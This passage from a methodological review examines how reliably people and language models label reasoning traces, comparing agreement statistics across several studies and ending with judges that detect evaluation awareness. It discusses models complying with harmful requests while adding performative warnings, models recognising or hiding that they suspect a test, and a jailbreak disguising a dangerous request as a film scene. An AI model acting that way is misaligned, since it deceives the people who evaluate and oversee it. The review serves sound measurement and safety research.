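Coders who did not help design a scheme can be a stricter test of its codebook. For *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited eight such coders to label traces in which models went along with harmful requests. The coders gave each sentence one of 16 labels, working in two groups of four on separate traces. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 for the first group (359 sentences) and 0.80 for the second (332 sentences). The coders reviewed their disagreements together only afterwards.

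These scores are higher than what Halim's coders achieved with their own scheme, but the recruits had been screened. Twelve people took a test, and the team kept the eight who scored above 60%. The test concentrated on labels that are easy to confuse, such as Risk Acknowledgement, where the model notes a possible harm, and Performative Safety, where it adds a warning but provides the harmful content anyway. Those who passed had already shown that they could draw these distinctions roughly as the authors did. Screening coders this way is sensible, but it probably makes the codebook look clearer than an average reader would find it.

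The choice of text may also have raised agreement. The two groups labelled 691 sentences from 13 traces in total, and the authors had read the same number of each to develop their categories, so these are almost certainly the same sentences. If so, the authors had already adjusted the categories to fit them, and new traces would probably contain more cases that the definitions don't cover.

In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had seven coders, three of them authors, label 84 passages from traces on mathematical and theorem-based problems. Three coders labelled each passage, and all seven had a degree in engineering or mathematics. GPT-5 had already chosen the passages' boundaries. The eight labels, which include Recall, Deduction and Arithmetic Computation, follow the stages of problem-solving in George Pólya's 1945 book *How to Solve It*.

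At least two of the three coders agreed on 81 passages (96.4%), and all three agreed on 50 (59.5%). Fleiss' kappa was 0.666. The 96.4% looks much better than the kappa because a majority among three people is easy to reach. Three people picking from eight labels at random would produce one 34% of the time. Pairs of coders gave the same label in about 72% of cases, which is the figure to compare with studies that used two coders.

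The kappa is just below 0.667, but with only 84 passages the shortfall is within sampling error, since a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 0.75. Separate scores for the authors and the other coders would be interesting, but a sample this small could show only a very large difference.

The sample also differs from a normal trace because Jeong and colleagues took up to 12 passages for each label, which made the labels about equally common. In the data for one of their models, Arithmetic Computation is nearly 12 times as common as Decomposition. A balanced sample tests the rarer labels fairly and stops their rarity from lowering kappa, but the result doesn't estimate agreement on whole traces. The test also covered only the eight operations in the main analysis, out of 28 in the full scheme. It left out Error Detection and Strategy Validation, which a study of self-correction would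 need most.

### When coders see more than the trace

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined reasoning that continues after a model has apparently settled on its answer. At each step, they used the model's internal state to estimate how strongly it was committed to the correct answer, then compared this estimate with what had appeared in the trace so far. They sorted the mismatches into five categories. Two of these are Premature Convergence, where the model commits to the answer at least two steps before it appears in the trace, and Confabulated Steps, where the trace continues while the commitment barely changes.

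Three people each labelled 100 cases with one category per case, and their agreement was 0.71 on Gwet's AC1. They saw both the trace and a summary of the model's commitment over time. Someone with that summary can identify Premature Convergence largely by comparing two points in time, so the score is weak evidence of how well people could recognise these categories from the text alone.

The coders were most reliable on Premature Convergence and Confabulated Steps. They most often confused Contradictory States, where the internal estimate strongly contradicts the trace, with Hidden Reasoning, where the estimate jumps but the stated answer doesn't change. The categories overlap by design, so a single case can meet both definitions. A coder who must choose one has to decide which is more important, so some disagreement is unavoidable even if everyone understands the definitions.

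AC1 also makes the result hard to interpret, because it can stay high when one category dominates. In the same study, three language models sorted 300 cases into the five categories and put 82% of their labels in Premature Convergence. Their AC1 was 0.78, but their Fleiss' kappa was 0.36. The human coders' AC1 of 0.71 would correspond to a kappa of 0.71 if they used the five categories equally often, but about 0.16 if their labels were as lopsided as the models'. Readers need a breakdown of the human labels to know which is closer.

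### Why the scores can't be ranked

| Study | Coders | Unit | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, steps | Four authors, two per trace | Ready-made step, usually a sentence | 8 | Alpha 0.885 |
| Lee and colleagues, links | The same four authors | Pair of ready-made steps | 14 and "no link" | Alpha 0.919 |
| Wang and colleagues | Two PhD students | Step | 15, one or two per step | Kappa 0.508 or 0.832, depending on the rule |
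| Halim and colleagues | The two people who built the scheme | Whole trace | 14 at the time of the test, several per trace | Kappa 0.71 |
| Kakkar and colleagues | Eight screened recruits, four per sentence | Sentence | 16 | Fleiss' kappa 0.74 and 0.80 |
| Jeong and colleagues | Seven people, three of them authors, three per passage | Ready-made passage | 8 | Fleiss' kappa 0.666 |
| Li and colleagues | Three people | Case with a summary of the model's commitment | 5 | AC1 0.71 |

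The ReasoningFlow and Jeong studies differ in almost every way, including who the coders were and how the researchers chose the text, so this table doesn't show that ReasoningFlow has the clearest categories or that Jeong's scheme has the least clear.

The number of labels doesn't explain the order of the scores. Two studies with eight labels got 0.885 and 0.666, and the recruits with 16 labels scored between them. A longer list gives coders more ways to differ, but it also lowers the agreement expected by chance, so kappa can rise or fall. When Wang and colleagues merged their 15 labels into four groups, exact agreement rose for all three pairs of machine coders, but kappa fell for two pairs and rose for the third. By contrast, *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) had three language models label the actions of AI agents and found lower agreement on detailed labels than on broad ones.

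Chen and colleagues found that larger units more often contain several behaviours, which should make it harder for coders to agree on a single label. Coders who can assign several labels don't have to choose one, but the agreement score then depends heavily on how the team treats partial matches.

Agreement also depends on the subject of the trace. Mathematics traces contain many lines of arithmetic that nobody would call planning or doubt, and these easy cases raise agreement. A trace about a political question has few such lines. ReasoningFlow's human coders worked on mathematics and science, but the team later applied the scheme by machine to arguments about topics such as whether to prohibit flag burning. The alpha of 0.885 is a poor guide to how well people would agree on those arguments.

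Discussion before the test may affect agreement the most. In the interview study by Jayasiriwardene and colleagues, kappa rose by 0.39 after the coders discussed their disagreements, more than most of the gaps in the table. Halim's coders discussed their disagreements at length before their test, while Kakkar's recruits held their joint review only afterward.

To compare two schemes fairly, researchers would have to give both codebooks to coders who didn't help write either one, have them label the same new traces divided into the same units, and score the results with the same measure. Half the coders should start with one scheme and half with the other, since practice on the first scheme they use would help them with the second.

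## Language models as coders

Labelling by hand is too slow for most studies of reasoning traces. The two PhD students in the MR-ALIGN study labelled about 65 and 86 steps an hour. At those speeds, one person would need 4,800 to 6,400 hours to label the 410,991 sentences in ThinkARM. Researchers therefore label a small sample themselves, give a language model the codebook and compare its labels with theirs. If the labels match well enough, the model labels the rest. That comparison is almost the only evidence that the full set of labels is reliable, and several published comparisons are weaker than their headline figures suggest.

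### From codebook to label

ThinkARM has a typical design. Li and colleagues had the machine coder work through each response in batches:

1. A program splits the response into sentences.
2. The prompt for each batch contains the guidebook, the mathematics problem, the whole response, the sentences already labelled (with their labels) and the numbered sentences to label next.
3. The coder returns a structured list with a short reason and one category for each sentence number.
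4. A program joins the batches into one sequence of labels.

The fixed format makes it easy to spot a skipped sentence or an invented category. The model writes its reason before the category, so the reason can influence the label. Li and colleagues ask for reasons in order to make the labels more reliable, but they don't compare labels produced with and without them. Showing the model its earlier labels should help it treat similar sentences alike, but it could also spread a mistake from one batch to the next.

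Some coders get much less context. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 one step at a time, without the steps before or after it. They defined reflection as a step that checks earlier reasoning, but GPT-5 couldn't see that reasoning. No coder could tell from "27 + 29 = 56" alone whether the model was working out a sum or checking one.

ReasoningFlow needed a more complex procedure because its coders also draw links between steps. When Lee and colleagues asked a model to split a whole trace, it sometimes altered the text or returned pieces of more than 10,000 characters, so they had a program split the trace into paragraphs first and repair mismatches afterwards. A model labels all the steps in one prompt, then gets a separate prompt for each step to identify which earlier steps lead to it. The models also tended to leave out the Conclusion label, so the team added a pass that requires at least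 one Conclusion in every trace. This works for finished traces, but it would also label a Conclusion in a trace that broke off before reaching an answer.

### GPT-5 against human labels

Li and colleagues chose a coder for ThinkARM by labelling traces from nine of their 100 problems by hand and running four language models on the same sentences. GPT-5 matched 86.3% of the human labels, with a kappa of 0.83. GPT-4.1 matched 86.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 82.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80.9%.

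The sample size is a little unclear. Li and colleagues give it as 7,067 sentences, but their tables comparing human and machine labels add up to 7,799. The smaller figure probably covers only the sentences from reasoning models, since that would reproduce the overall accuracy. Either number is low for nine problems, which should have supplied about 37,000 of the 410,991 sentences. The sample must therefore leave out many traces or consist of unusually short ones, so GPT-5's accuracy on the longest traces is less certain.

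GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 by only 18 sentences. The table shows how often people and each of the two models used each label.

| Label | People | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 289 | 295 | 329 |
| Analyze | 1,407 | 1,115 | 1,561 |
| Plan | 774 | 637 | 890 |
| Implement | 2,666 | 2,976 | 2,670 |
| Explore | 654 | 677 | 562 |
| Verify | 1,148 | 1,249 | 855 |
| Monitor | 445 | 392 | 521 |
| Answer | 416 | 458 | 411 |

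The two models have almost the same kappa, but GPT-4.1 labeled 26% fewer sentences as checking than people did, and GPT-5 labeled 9% more. If GPT-4.1 had matched the human labels on 19 more sentences, Li and colleagues would presumably have chosen it, and their charts might have shown about a third less checking.

GPT-4.1 does not always undercount checking, so researchers cannot simply adjust its counts upward. In the SAT study, Li and colleagues used the same model with an earlier guidebook, and it labelled 28.4% of the test sentences Verify, compared with 20.3% for the human coders. The direction of the error depends on the text and the instructions as well as the model.

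The instructions may also explain GPT-5's most common mistake. It gave the label Implement to 225 sentences that people had labelled Analyze, about a fifth of its errors. The ThinkARM guidebook assigns sentences like "Let's denote..." to Analyze in one place and lists "Let's denote x=10..." under Implement in another. It also gives "Therefore" as a sign of Analyze and "Therefore, P(1)=-1" as a sign of Implement. A careful person trained only on the guidebook would also struggle with some of these sentences.

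GPT-5's kappa of 0.83 is hard to judge without knowing how well human coders agree with one another. Li and colleagues don't report this, or how many people labelled each sentence, and the main text of the SAT study doesn't give the level of agreement its coders had to reach. If two trained people would reach 0.95 on these sentences, GPT-5 is well short of human performance. If they would reach only 0.80, GPT-5 is about as good as a person, and the reference labels contain many debatable choices.

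In ReasoningFlow, Lee and colleagues compare how well people agree with each other and with models. For step types, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.885 between people and 0.820 between people and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash. For links, it was 0.919 between people but only 0.677 between people and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best models therefore agree with people nearly as well as people agree with each other on step types, but much less well on links. These scores may overstate the models' reliability, because the team tested them on the same traces it had used to improve the guidelines and examples in the prompts.

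### A good average and the categories behind it

Chen and colleagues had a harder labelling task, with 17 categories and more than one label allowed per step. They used CAPO, the automated search described earlier, to improve the prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash by rewriting it in response to the coder's mistakes.

The search starts from one prompt and ten altered versions of it. In each of four rounds, the program makes four new prompts by merging pairs of good ones and five more by altering existing ones, then keeps the best eight. This produces 47 prompts in total. With that many, some will score well partly by luck, so Chen and colleagues kept half of their 30 human-labelled traces for testing.

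The resulting coder's kappa with the human labels was 0.811 for all categories pooled, but only 0.594 when calculated for each category and then averaged. If the ten best categories averaged 0.80, for example, the other seven would average only 0.30. Chen and colleagues say the low scores are mainly in rare categories, including Counterfactual Thinking and Causal Attribution, which both belong to the Reflection group. The claim that current models reflect only superficially depends on how rarely such categories occur, so a coder that missed half the cases of Causal Attribution would make the models look more superficial than they are.

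As a second check, the team tested whether the human and machine labels showed similar differences between correct and incorrect traces. For the four categories behind the main findings, the difference in the machine labels fell within the range estimated from the human labels. But all four ranges include zero. For Information Organisation, the range runs from 6.7 percentage points less in correct traces to 9.4 points more, so the machine labels could have shown a difference in either direction and still passed.

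### Labels that the machine filled in first

A more basic problem with the kappa of 0.811 is that the human coders did not label the traces independently of CAPO. To save time, Chen and colleagues had CAPO label the traces first, and the human coders then corrected the labels they thought were wrong. The team used these corrected labels to measure how well CAPO matched human coders.

Reviewing a suggested label is easier than choosing one from a list of 17, and reviewers often keep a suggestion that seems plausible, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose the model's label matches the one a person working alone would have chosen on 75% of steps. If reviewers change the label on only half of the remaining steps, the final labels will match the model's on 87.5%. The extra 12.5 points come from labels the reviewers would not have chosen on their own.

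Filling in labels first is quicker and leaves coders more time for difficult steps. But without some traces that people labelled from scratch, Chen and colleagues can't tell whether coders agreed with the labels or just accepted them. They also used half of the corrected traces to tune the prompt, so any of CAPO's labelling tendencies that survived the review became part of the target for the search.

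Lee and colleagues scored their machine coders by F1, which is high only if the machine reproduces most of the human labels and adds few of its own.

| What the coder labels | F1 against independent human labels | F1 against machine labels that one person corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Step types | 0.865 | 0.909 |
| Links between steps | 0.646 | 0.869 |

Anchoring may not explain the whole difference, because the traces also differed. The independent labels cover 31 traces from one reasoning model on mathematics and science questions. The corrected labels cover 30 traces from a corpus of five models, two of which don't reason at length, and ten of the 30 are arguments about public issues. Shorter or simpler traces could have raised the scores. But the Gemini 3.1 Pro service failed repeatedly on 289 of the corpus's 1,260 traces, so the team used the weaker Gemini 3 Flash for the links in those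 traces. That would have lowered the score if any of them were in the sample.

Even so, anchoring probably explains part of the jump in the score for links. Reviewers can check the label on each step in turn, but to find a link the machine missed, they have to search the earlier steps as thoroughly as if the machine had done nothing. Lee and colleagues themselves expect that labelling from scratch would have given lower scores. A team could measure the effect by giving the same traces to two groups of coders, one with the machine's labels filled in and one without.

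### When machines agree with each other

Human labels are expensive, so some teams compare one machine coder with another instead. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort steps into categories such as reflection and backtracking. GPT-5 and GPT-4o agreed on about 94% of steps, and every pair of coders agreed on more than 85%. The team concluded from these results that its labels were reliable.

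How strongly 94% agreement indicates reliability depends on how many steps belong in "others". If both models put 85% of steps there, 10% in reflection and 5% in backtracking, kappa would be about 0.77. If the shares were 95%, 3% and 2%, kappa would be 0.38.

The 85% figure also includes a fourth coder, a keyword search for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "another way". The language models' agreement with this search is evidence that their labels largely follow the wording of the steps, which isn't surprising when the prompt contains no context. If a model repeats a calculation to check it, but nothing in the wording marks it as a check, all four coders will probably miss it and agree on the wrong label.

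Agreement between machines is useful evidence of accuracy only if their errors are independent. Suppose three coders each mislabel 20% of steps in a yes/no category. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10.4% of steps. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong on 20%, even though the coders agree 100% of the time. Language models may well share mistakes, since they learn from similar text and receive the same codebook. In ThinkARM's test, all four models chose Implement for many sentences that the human coders had labelled Analyze, from 101 sentences for GPT-4.1 to 225 for GPT-5. A flaw in the guidebook may be the cause, in which case a fifth model would probably do the same.

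Disagreement between machines can also be hard to interpret. For ReasonOps, Lee and colleagues gave three language models the name, description and 12 typical sentence openings for each of the seven categories, then had them label 350 passages, 50 from each category. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the ReasonOps label on 76.0% of passages, GPT-5.4 Mini on 71.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 69.7%. Adding three example passages per category raised Sonnet's match rate to 74.6%.

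Random guessing would score 14.3%, so the categories are clearly recognisable. But the scores measure agreement with the ReasonOps lookup table, which labels a passage by its opening words. When a judge disagrees with the table, the judge may have mislabelled the passage, or it may have labelled it correctly by using the text after the opening words. Human labels would be needed to tell which happened. Sonnet was not an independent judge, because Lee and colleagues also used it to choose the number of categories, though its low score gives no sign that this helped.

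### Labels made from other labels

Once a set of categories has a working prompt, other teams can use it on new traces. In *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to predict their confidence in their current answer, which shortened their reasoning by up to 25% without a significant loss of accuracy. They then labelled traces from before and after training with ThinkARM's eight categories and measured how much text had shifted between categories. Several rival methods caused large shifts in categories such as Implement, Explore and Verify, while the confidence training left the mix mostly unchanged.

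ThinkARM's human labels cover traces from nine Omni-MATH problems, and Li and colleagues used them to choose GPT-5 as the coder. Hosseini and colleagues applied the categories to a different set of competition problems and to models from other families, including Gemma and Nemotron, so ThinkARM's 86.3% doesn't measure how accurate the labels are on those traces.

The distance from human labels grows if a team saves money by training a small classifier on a large model's labels. Suppose the classifier has a kappa of 0.75 against GPT-5's labels, which would mean about 80% agreement at ThinkARM's mix of categories. GPT-5 agrees with people on about 86% of sentences, so the classifier could agree with people on anywhere from 66% to 94%. Agreement would be 66% if the classifier departed from GPT-5 only where GPT-5 was right, and 94% if it corrected all of GPT-5's mistakes. If the two models' errors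 were unrelated, agreement would be about 69% and kappa about 0.61.

The 0.75 measures only how well the classifier imitates GPT-5. In the SAT study, Li and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, directly on human labels and tested it on human labels it hadn't seen. It reached 73.2% accuracy and a kappa of 0.671. That kappa is lower than 0.75, but it measures agreement with human labels, which is what most readers will want to know.

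### A test for replacing human coders

A fixed kappa threshold for deciding whether a model codes well enough does not account for how hard the task is for people. Jeong and colleagues found that GPT-5 matched the majority label on 64 of 84 passages, or 76%, while pairs of their human coders agreed on about 72%. A majority label is easier to match than another person's label because voting removes some individual slips, so the higher figure does not show that GPT-5 was better than a typical coder.

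Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a fairer comparison in *The alternative annotator test for LLM-as-a-judge*. The idea is to ask whether the machine fits in with a group of human coders about as well as one of its members does:

1. At least three people independently label the same sample of units, and the machine labels it too.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. On each unit, whichever of the machine and that person matches more of the remaining people does better. If they match equally many, both get credit.
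3. The researcher calculates the share of units on which the machine did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the machine.
4. A statistical test checks whether the machine's share is above the person's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the machine is, and the suggested values run from 0.1 for crowd workers to 0.2 for experts.
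5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The machine passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose the machine does better than one coder on 8 of 100 units, the coder does better on 12, and they tie on 80. Counting ties for both, the machine's share is 0.88 and the coder's is 0.92, a gap of 0.04 with a standard error of about 0.045. With an allowance of 0.15, the machine passes comfortably. With an allowance of 0.10, the same labels are not quite enough for significance at the usual 5% level. A team should therefore choose the allowance before it sees the results.

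The test assumes that the human coders are competent and worked without seeing the machine's labels. It also assumes that the units are independent, but steps from the same trace are not. A machine with a systematic bias, such as GPT-4.1's underuse of the Verify label, can still pass if the bias affects few enough units.

The test is also weak for rare categories, because a model can pass without finding a single case. Suppose each person labels 4% of steps as backtracking and a model never uses the label. The model and the person agree on the other 96%, so the person's advantage can't exceed 0.04. That is well below even the smallest suggested allowance, so the model will pass if there are enough steps. A team that cares about backtracking has to give those steps more weight or test on a sample that contains many more of them.

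Few trace studies have enough labels to run the test. Lee and colleagues had two people label each ReasoningFlow trace, one fewer than the test requires. Jeong and colleagues had enough coders, but each labelled only about 36 passages. Chen and colleagues cite Calderon's work but don't report a result from the test.

### When a machine coder is worth using

The main argument for machine coders is scale. Lee and colleagues put the cost of labelling 247,700 steps and their links at about $2,600, or roughly a cent a step. The true cost may have been lower, because their figure for the traces that Gemini 3 Flash labelled alone matches the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more expensive model. Cheap labels also make it practical to fix a codebook late in a project. If Li and colleagues removed the contradictions from their guidebook, a machine could relabel every sentence, which would take human coders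 thousands of hours.

Repeatability is a limited advantage of using language models as coders, because other researchers can send the same prompt to the same model only while its developer keeps offering it. Chen and colleagues used a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and developers usually withdraw preview versions. An open-weight model would avoid this problem, because other researchers could keep a copy. Lee and colleagues call their coders Gemini 3.1 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro in one place and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro in another, so a reader can't be sure which versions to use. A newer model may well label more accurately than these coders, but it will also make different errors, so a team that switches models halfway through a comparison can mistake the effect of the switch for a change in the traces.

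Small changes to the prompt also affect accuracy. In the SAT study, Li and colleagues found that adding the guidebook raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on sentences from 59.5% to 67.6%. Adding examples to the guidebook raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 57.7% to 60.9% but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 65.5% to 62.6%. With the guidebook and examples, GPT-4.1 scored 68.1% on all the labelled sentences but 80.5% on the 30% that the team set aside to compare it with trained classifiers. This gap is unexplained and far too large to come from random variation between sentences, and quoting only one of the two figures gives a misleading impression of GPT-4.1's accuracy.

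A current language model with a clear codebook is probably still accurate enough to detect a large difference between models in a common category, provided that people have independently labelled a sample from every model in the comparison. Refusing to use language models as coders would mean giving up most large studies of traces.

Rare categories need more human work than the published studies have included. People can check every step the model puts in a rare category, which removes the false alarms but doesn't reveal the cases it missed. If the category covers 0.5% of steps and the model misses half of those steps, a person who reads a thousand randomly chosen steps will find only two or three of the missed cases.

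## Labels for goals, self-monitoring and awareness of the situation

When a model writes "I will factor the polynomial", a coder can read on to see whether it does. The rest of the trace may not help the coder interpret a sentence like "this looks like a test of my honesty", because the model may give the same answer whether or not it suspects a test. The coder then has to decide from that sentence alone whether the model suspects a test, is describing the style of the question, or is repeating a phrase common in its training data.

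Labels for goals, self-monitoring and awareness all require this kind of inference, because they describe a state of the model rather than a step written in the trace. Routine phrasing makes the inference harder. Many traces open with a line like "Okay, so I need to find x", which could show the model setting itself a goal or could simply be how its traces begin. Similarly, "Hmm, wait", which ThinkARM's scheme would label Monitor, could show the model checking itself or could be a stock phrase.

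In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), one person and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B each labelled the same 56 steps from eight runs by AI agents. The person labelled 11 steps as planning and the model labelled 22. Cohen's kappa for planning was 0.22, which implies that they both applied the label to only seven steps. Kappa for retrieval was higher, at 0.43, perhaps because looking something up leaves a visible action. But a rough 95% interval for the planning kappa runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, so the difference between the two kappas could easily be due to chance.

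### Twenty-eight elements of thinking

A much larger study put labels for mental states at the centre of its scheme. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, drew up a list of 28 "cognitive elements" from research on human thought. (They are a different team from the one behind ThinkARM.) The elements fall into four groups:

- four invariants, which are properties that sound reasoning keeps throughout, such as logical coherence
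- five meta-cognitive controls, with which a reasoner directs and monitors its own thinking
- seven representations, which are ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause or by time
- twelve operations, which include verification, backtracking and backward chaining

The table describes the five controls. The third column uses the team's example of a child building a Lego spaceship, and the phrases in the last column are invented.

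| Control | What it covers | The child with the Lego | A phrase that a coder might have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Judging one's own knowledge and ability, and whether the task is solvable | Asks whether they know what a spaceship looks like | "I know this formula." |
| Context awareness | Understanding one's circumstances, including other people | Takes account of a friend who is building too | "The manager wants this by Friday." |
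| Strategy selection | Choosing an approach that suits the task | Decides whether to plan first or build by trial and error | "Maybe substitution is easier." |
| Goal management | Setting, ordering and changing goals | Leaves the wings to add a windshield | "Okay, so I need to find x." |
| Evaluation | Judging whether the reasoning as a whole is going well | Wonders whether the building is too slow | "This is getting messy." |

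Evaluation is easy to confuse with verification, one of the twelve operations. Verification means checking a particular step or conclusion, whereas evaluation means judging whether the whole approach is working. "Is this right?" could be either, and the coder may have to guess what "this" refers to.

One of the team's examples shows the problem with routine phrasing. Olmo-3-7B had to work out why a close friend was slow to answer texts. Its trace begins "Okay, so I need to figure out what's going on", and that sentence is labeled goal management. The sentence states a goal, but the problem had already set it. A coder using Schoenfeld's episodes would probably choose Read. If every opening of this kind counts as goal management, the label partly measures how models begin their traces.

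### How the team scored the traces

Li and colleagues wrote guidelines for each element, with a definition, signs to look for in the text, a three-level scoring guide and worked examples. To develop them, the team recorded 18 people thinking aloud while they solved problems. Two annotators scored each of these pilot traces for all 28 elements as absent (0), partially present (1) or present (2). When their scores differed, the team kept the lower one. The team then used these scores as reference labels while revising the prompts for GPT-4.1. In each round of revision, the same two annotators reviewed the model's labels and reasons.

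Keeping the lower of the two annotators' scores is cautious, since one overgenerous annotator can't add an element to the reference labels alone. But it also hides disagreement, because scores of 2 and 0 become 0, as if both annotators had found nothing. Suppose each annotator finds self-awareness in 30% of traces. The reference labels will show it in 30% if the annotators chose the same traces, but in only 9% if their choices were unrelated. An element that people find hard to recognise will therefore look rarer in the reference labels than either annotator thought it was, and a prompt tuned to those labels may be too strict about it.

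GPT-4.1 then scored 192,212 traces, producing nearly 5.4 million scores. Most of these traces were answers to text problems by 16 open-weight models. Another 18,000 came from a dataset of image problems, and GPT-4.1 had itself helped refine some of them.

The version of the paper current in November 2026 gives no agreement figure for any of these traces. It also gives none for the pilot, either between the two annotators or between them and GPT-4.1, although one could be calculated from the annotators' original scores. A pilot figure would be useful but incomplete, because the pilot traces are transcripts of human speech, while nearly all the traces in the study are text from models.

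The paper's only agreement figure is for a different task, labelling 1,598 research papers by which of the 28 elements each set out to study. On a subset of these, two people and GPT-4.1 reached an intraclass correlation of 0.593, which the team calls moderate. That figure is the reliability of the three coders' average score. By the standard conversion, the reliability of a single coder would be about 0.33, which is more relevant because GPT-4.1 labelled the full set alone. The team revised the prompt using the people's feedback, so the final labels may be better than this figure suggests. But the topic of a research paper is usually explicit, so there is no obvious reason to expect higher agreement on whether a trace shows self-awareness.

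### What the scores showed about self-monitoring

To compare models with people, the team wrote 30 problems that need no expert knowledge. They were story problems with a definite answer, problems that require a diagnosis and a remedy, and case analyses with no single right answer. The comparison used 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud and 450 traces from 15 models. The table gives the average scores for the five controls on the scale from 0 to 2, adjusted for trace length, a complication discussed in the next section.

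| Control | People | Models | People's change from story problems to case analyses | Models' change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.86 | 0.80 | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Context awareness | 0.62 | 0.51 | +0.66 | +0.79 |
| Strategy selection | 0.66 | 0.84 | +0.52 | +0.67 |
| Goal management | 0.79 | 1.21 | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Evaluation | 0.61 | 0.94 | −0.08 | −0.72 |

Models scored higher than people on 25 of the 28 elements, so Li and colleagues draw attention to the two controls on which people scored higher, self-awareness and context awareness. The gaps are only 0.06 and 0.11 points. If GPT-4.1 gave one undeserved point to six in every hundred human traces, that would produce a gap of about 0.06.

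Some of the gap may come from people playing the part that a problem gives them. The problem about the slow friend addresses the solver as "you", and the person whose trace the team prints answered in character, explaining that "timely texting is important to me". This passage was labelled self-awareness, though the definition concerns knowledge and ability rather than feelings. Olmo-3-7B wrote about the situation that "the user described", as an outsider would. Rewriting the problems in the third person would test this explanation.

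The figures for evaluation are harder to dismiss. Models scored 0.72 points lower on case analyses than on story problems, while people's scores hardly differed. The team suggests that models monitor their work mainly where they can recompute an answer, possibly because developers train them on problems with checkable answers. Random labelling errors probably didn't create this pattern, but a systematic error could have. For example, a model might monitor its reasoning in a case analysis by writing "this ignores the tenants", and GPT-4.1 might not label that as evaluation. To rule this out, people would need to label a sample of model traces for both kinds of problem.

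Self-awareness also related differently to success in people and models. People's scores were slightly lower in correct traces than in incorrect ones, by 0.06, while models' scores were 0.33 higher. The team quotes people who failed saying "I am not good at this type of problems", but the definition also covers "I know how to do this". The label may therefore reflect mostly doubt in people and mostly confidence in models. The pattern wasn't stable even among models, since self-awareness was weakly associated with wrong answers on algorithmic problems in the team's larger collection of traces.

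One result supports the labels as a whole. For each type of problem, the team found a sequence of elements that was common in successful traces, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned it into written advice. The advice raised the strongest models' accuracy by 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems and 18.8 on dilemmas, though weaker models did worse overall. Labels that were pure noise would be unlikely to produce useful advice. But the team compared the advice only with no advice, and the longest prompt ran to 1,215 words, so other sensible advice of that length might have helped too. The sequence for dilemmas also contains only one of the five controls, strategy selection, so the gain is weak evidence about the labels for goals or self-awareness.

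### Two meanings of awareness

Context awareness differs in meaning from "situational awareness", a similar-sounding term from AI safety research. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) takes the safety term from Berglund and colleagues (2023). In this sense, a model is situationally aware if it knows that it is a model and can recognise whether people are testing it or using it in earnest. Evaluation awareness is the second half of this definition. The invented sentences below show where the two labels overlap.

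| Sentence in a trace | Context awareness | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| "The nurse and the manager want different things." | Yes | No |
| "My friend is warm in person but slow to text." | Yes | No |
| "I'm a language model, so I can't visit the site." | Perhaps, though self-awareness may fit better | Yes |
| "The user may be checking whether I'll lie." | Yes, because it concerns another person's intentions | Yes |

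The scores suggest that sentences like the first two account for much of the context awareness that GPT-4.1 found. Both people and models scored far higher on case analyses, which typically describe several people with competing interests. That increase is probably due more to the problems than to the people and models solving them.

Li and colleagues report that context awareness is among the rarest elements in every model's traces. The label does not refer to noticing tests, so this finding does not show that models seldom notice them. "Evaluation" is also easy to misread. In the 28-element scheme it means a reasoner's judgement of its own progress, whereas in the phrase "evaluation awareness" it means someone else's test of the model.

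### A judge with three prompts

To measure evaluation awareness, researchers often use a language model, called a judge, to label whether each trace contains a statement that the traced model might be under test. Published checks on these judges tend to be small.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied Qwen3-32B's answers to 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often led the model to mention a test. The model answered each request 500 times, and GPT-5-mini labelled the results in three stages:

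1. It looked for an explicit mention that someone might be evaluating the model, and copied out the words.
2. It removed false alarms, such as traces in which the model thought that its own job was to evaluate something.
3. It sorted the remaining traces by what the model thought the user was testing. The choices were its capabilities, its safety, both or neither.

The first-stage prompt includes examples that don't count as the model saying it is being tested. In one, the model writes that the user is disguising a dangerous request as a film scene. This describes an attempt to get around the model's rules but doesn't mention a test.

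One person checked the first two stages on 40 traces without seeing the judge's labels. The person and the judge agreed on 36 traces, with a kappa of 0.80 (95% interval 0.59 to 0.95). They agreed on 18 of the 20 traces that the judge had marked as genuine, all ten in which it had found nothing, and eight of the ten that it had rejected as false alarms.

A kappa of 0.80 is respectable for a sample of this size, but the sample was chosen so that half the traces were positive. In the main set of answers, the judge found no awareness in about two-thirds of traces, so there is no reason to expect the same kappa there. The check also shows only that the judge can reproduce one person's labels.

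### The same judge with two rubrics

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) show in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* how much the wording of the instructions can matter. They had GPT-5.4 score 30,000 responses twice. The prompts came from MASK, a set of questions for testing honesty that often give the model a role and a reason to mislead someone.

The strict rubric runs from 0 for no awareness to 3 for a model that changes its answer because it thinks someone is judging it. It defines every score and counts only reasoning tied to being tested or watched, and the judge must choose the lower score when unsure. The loose rubric runs from 0 to 100 and defines only those two scores.

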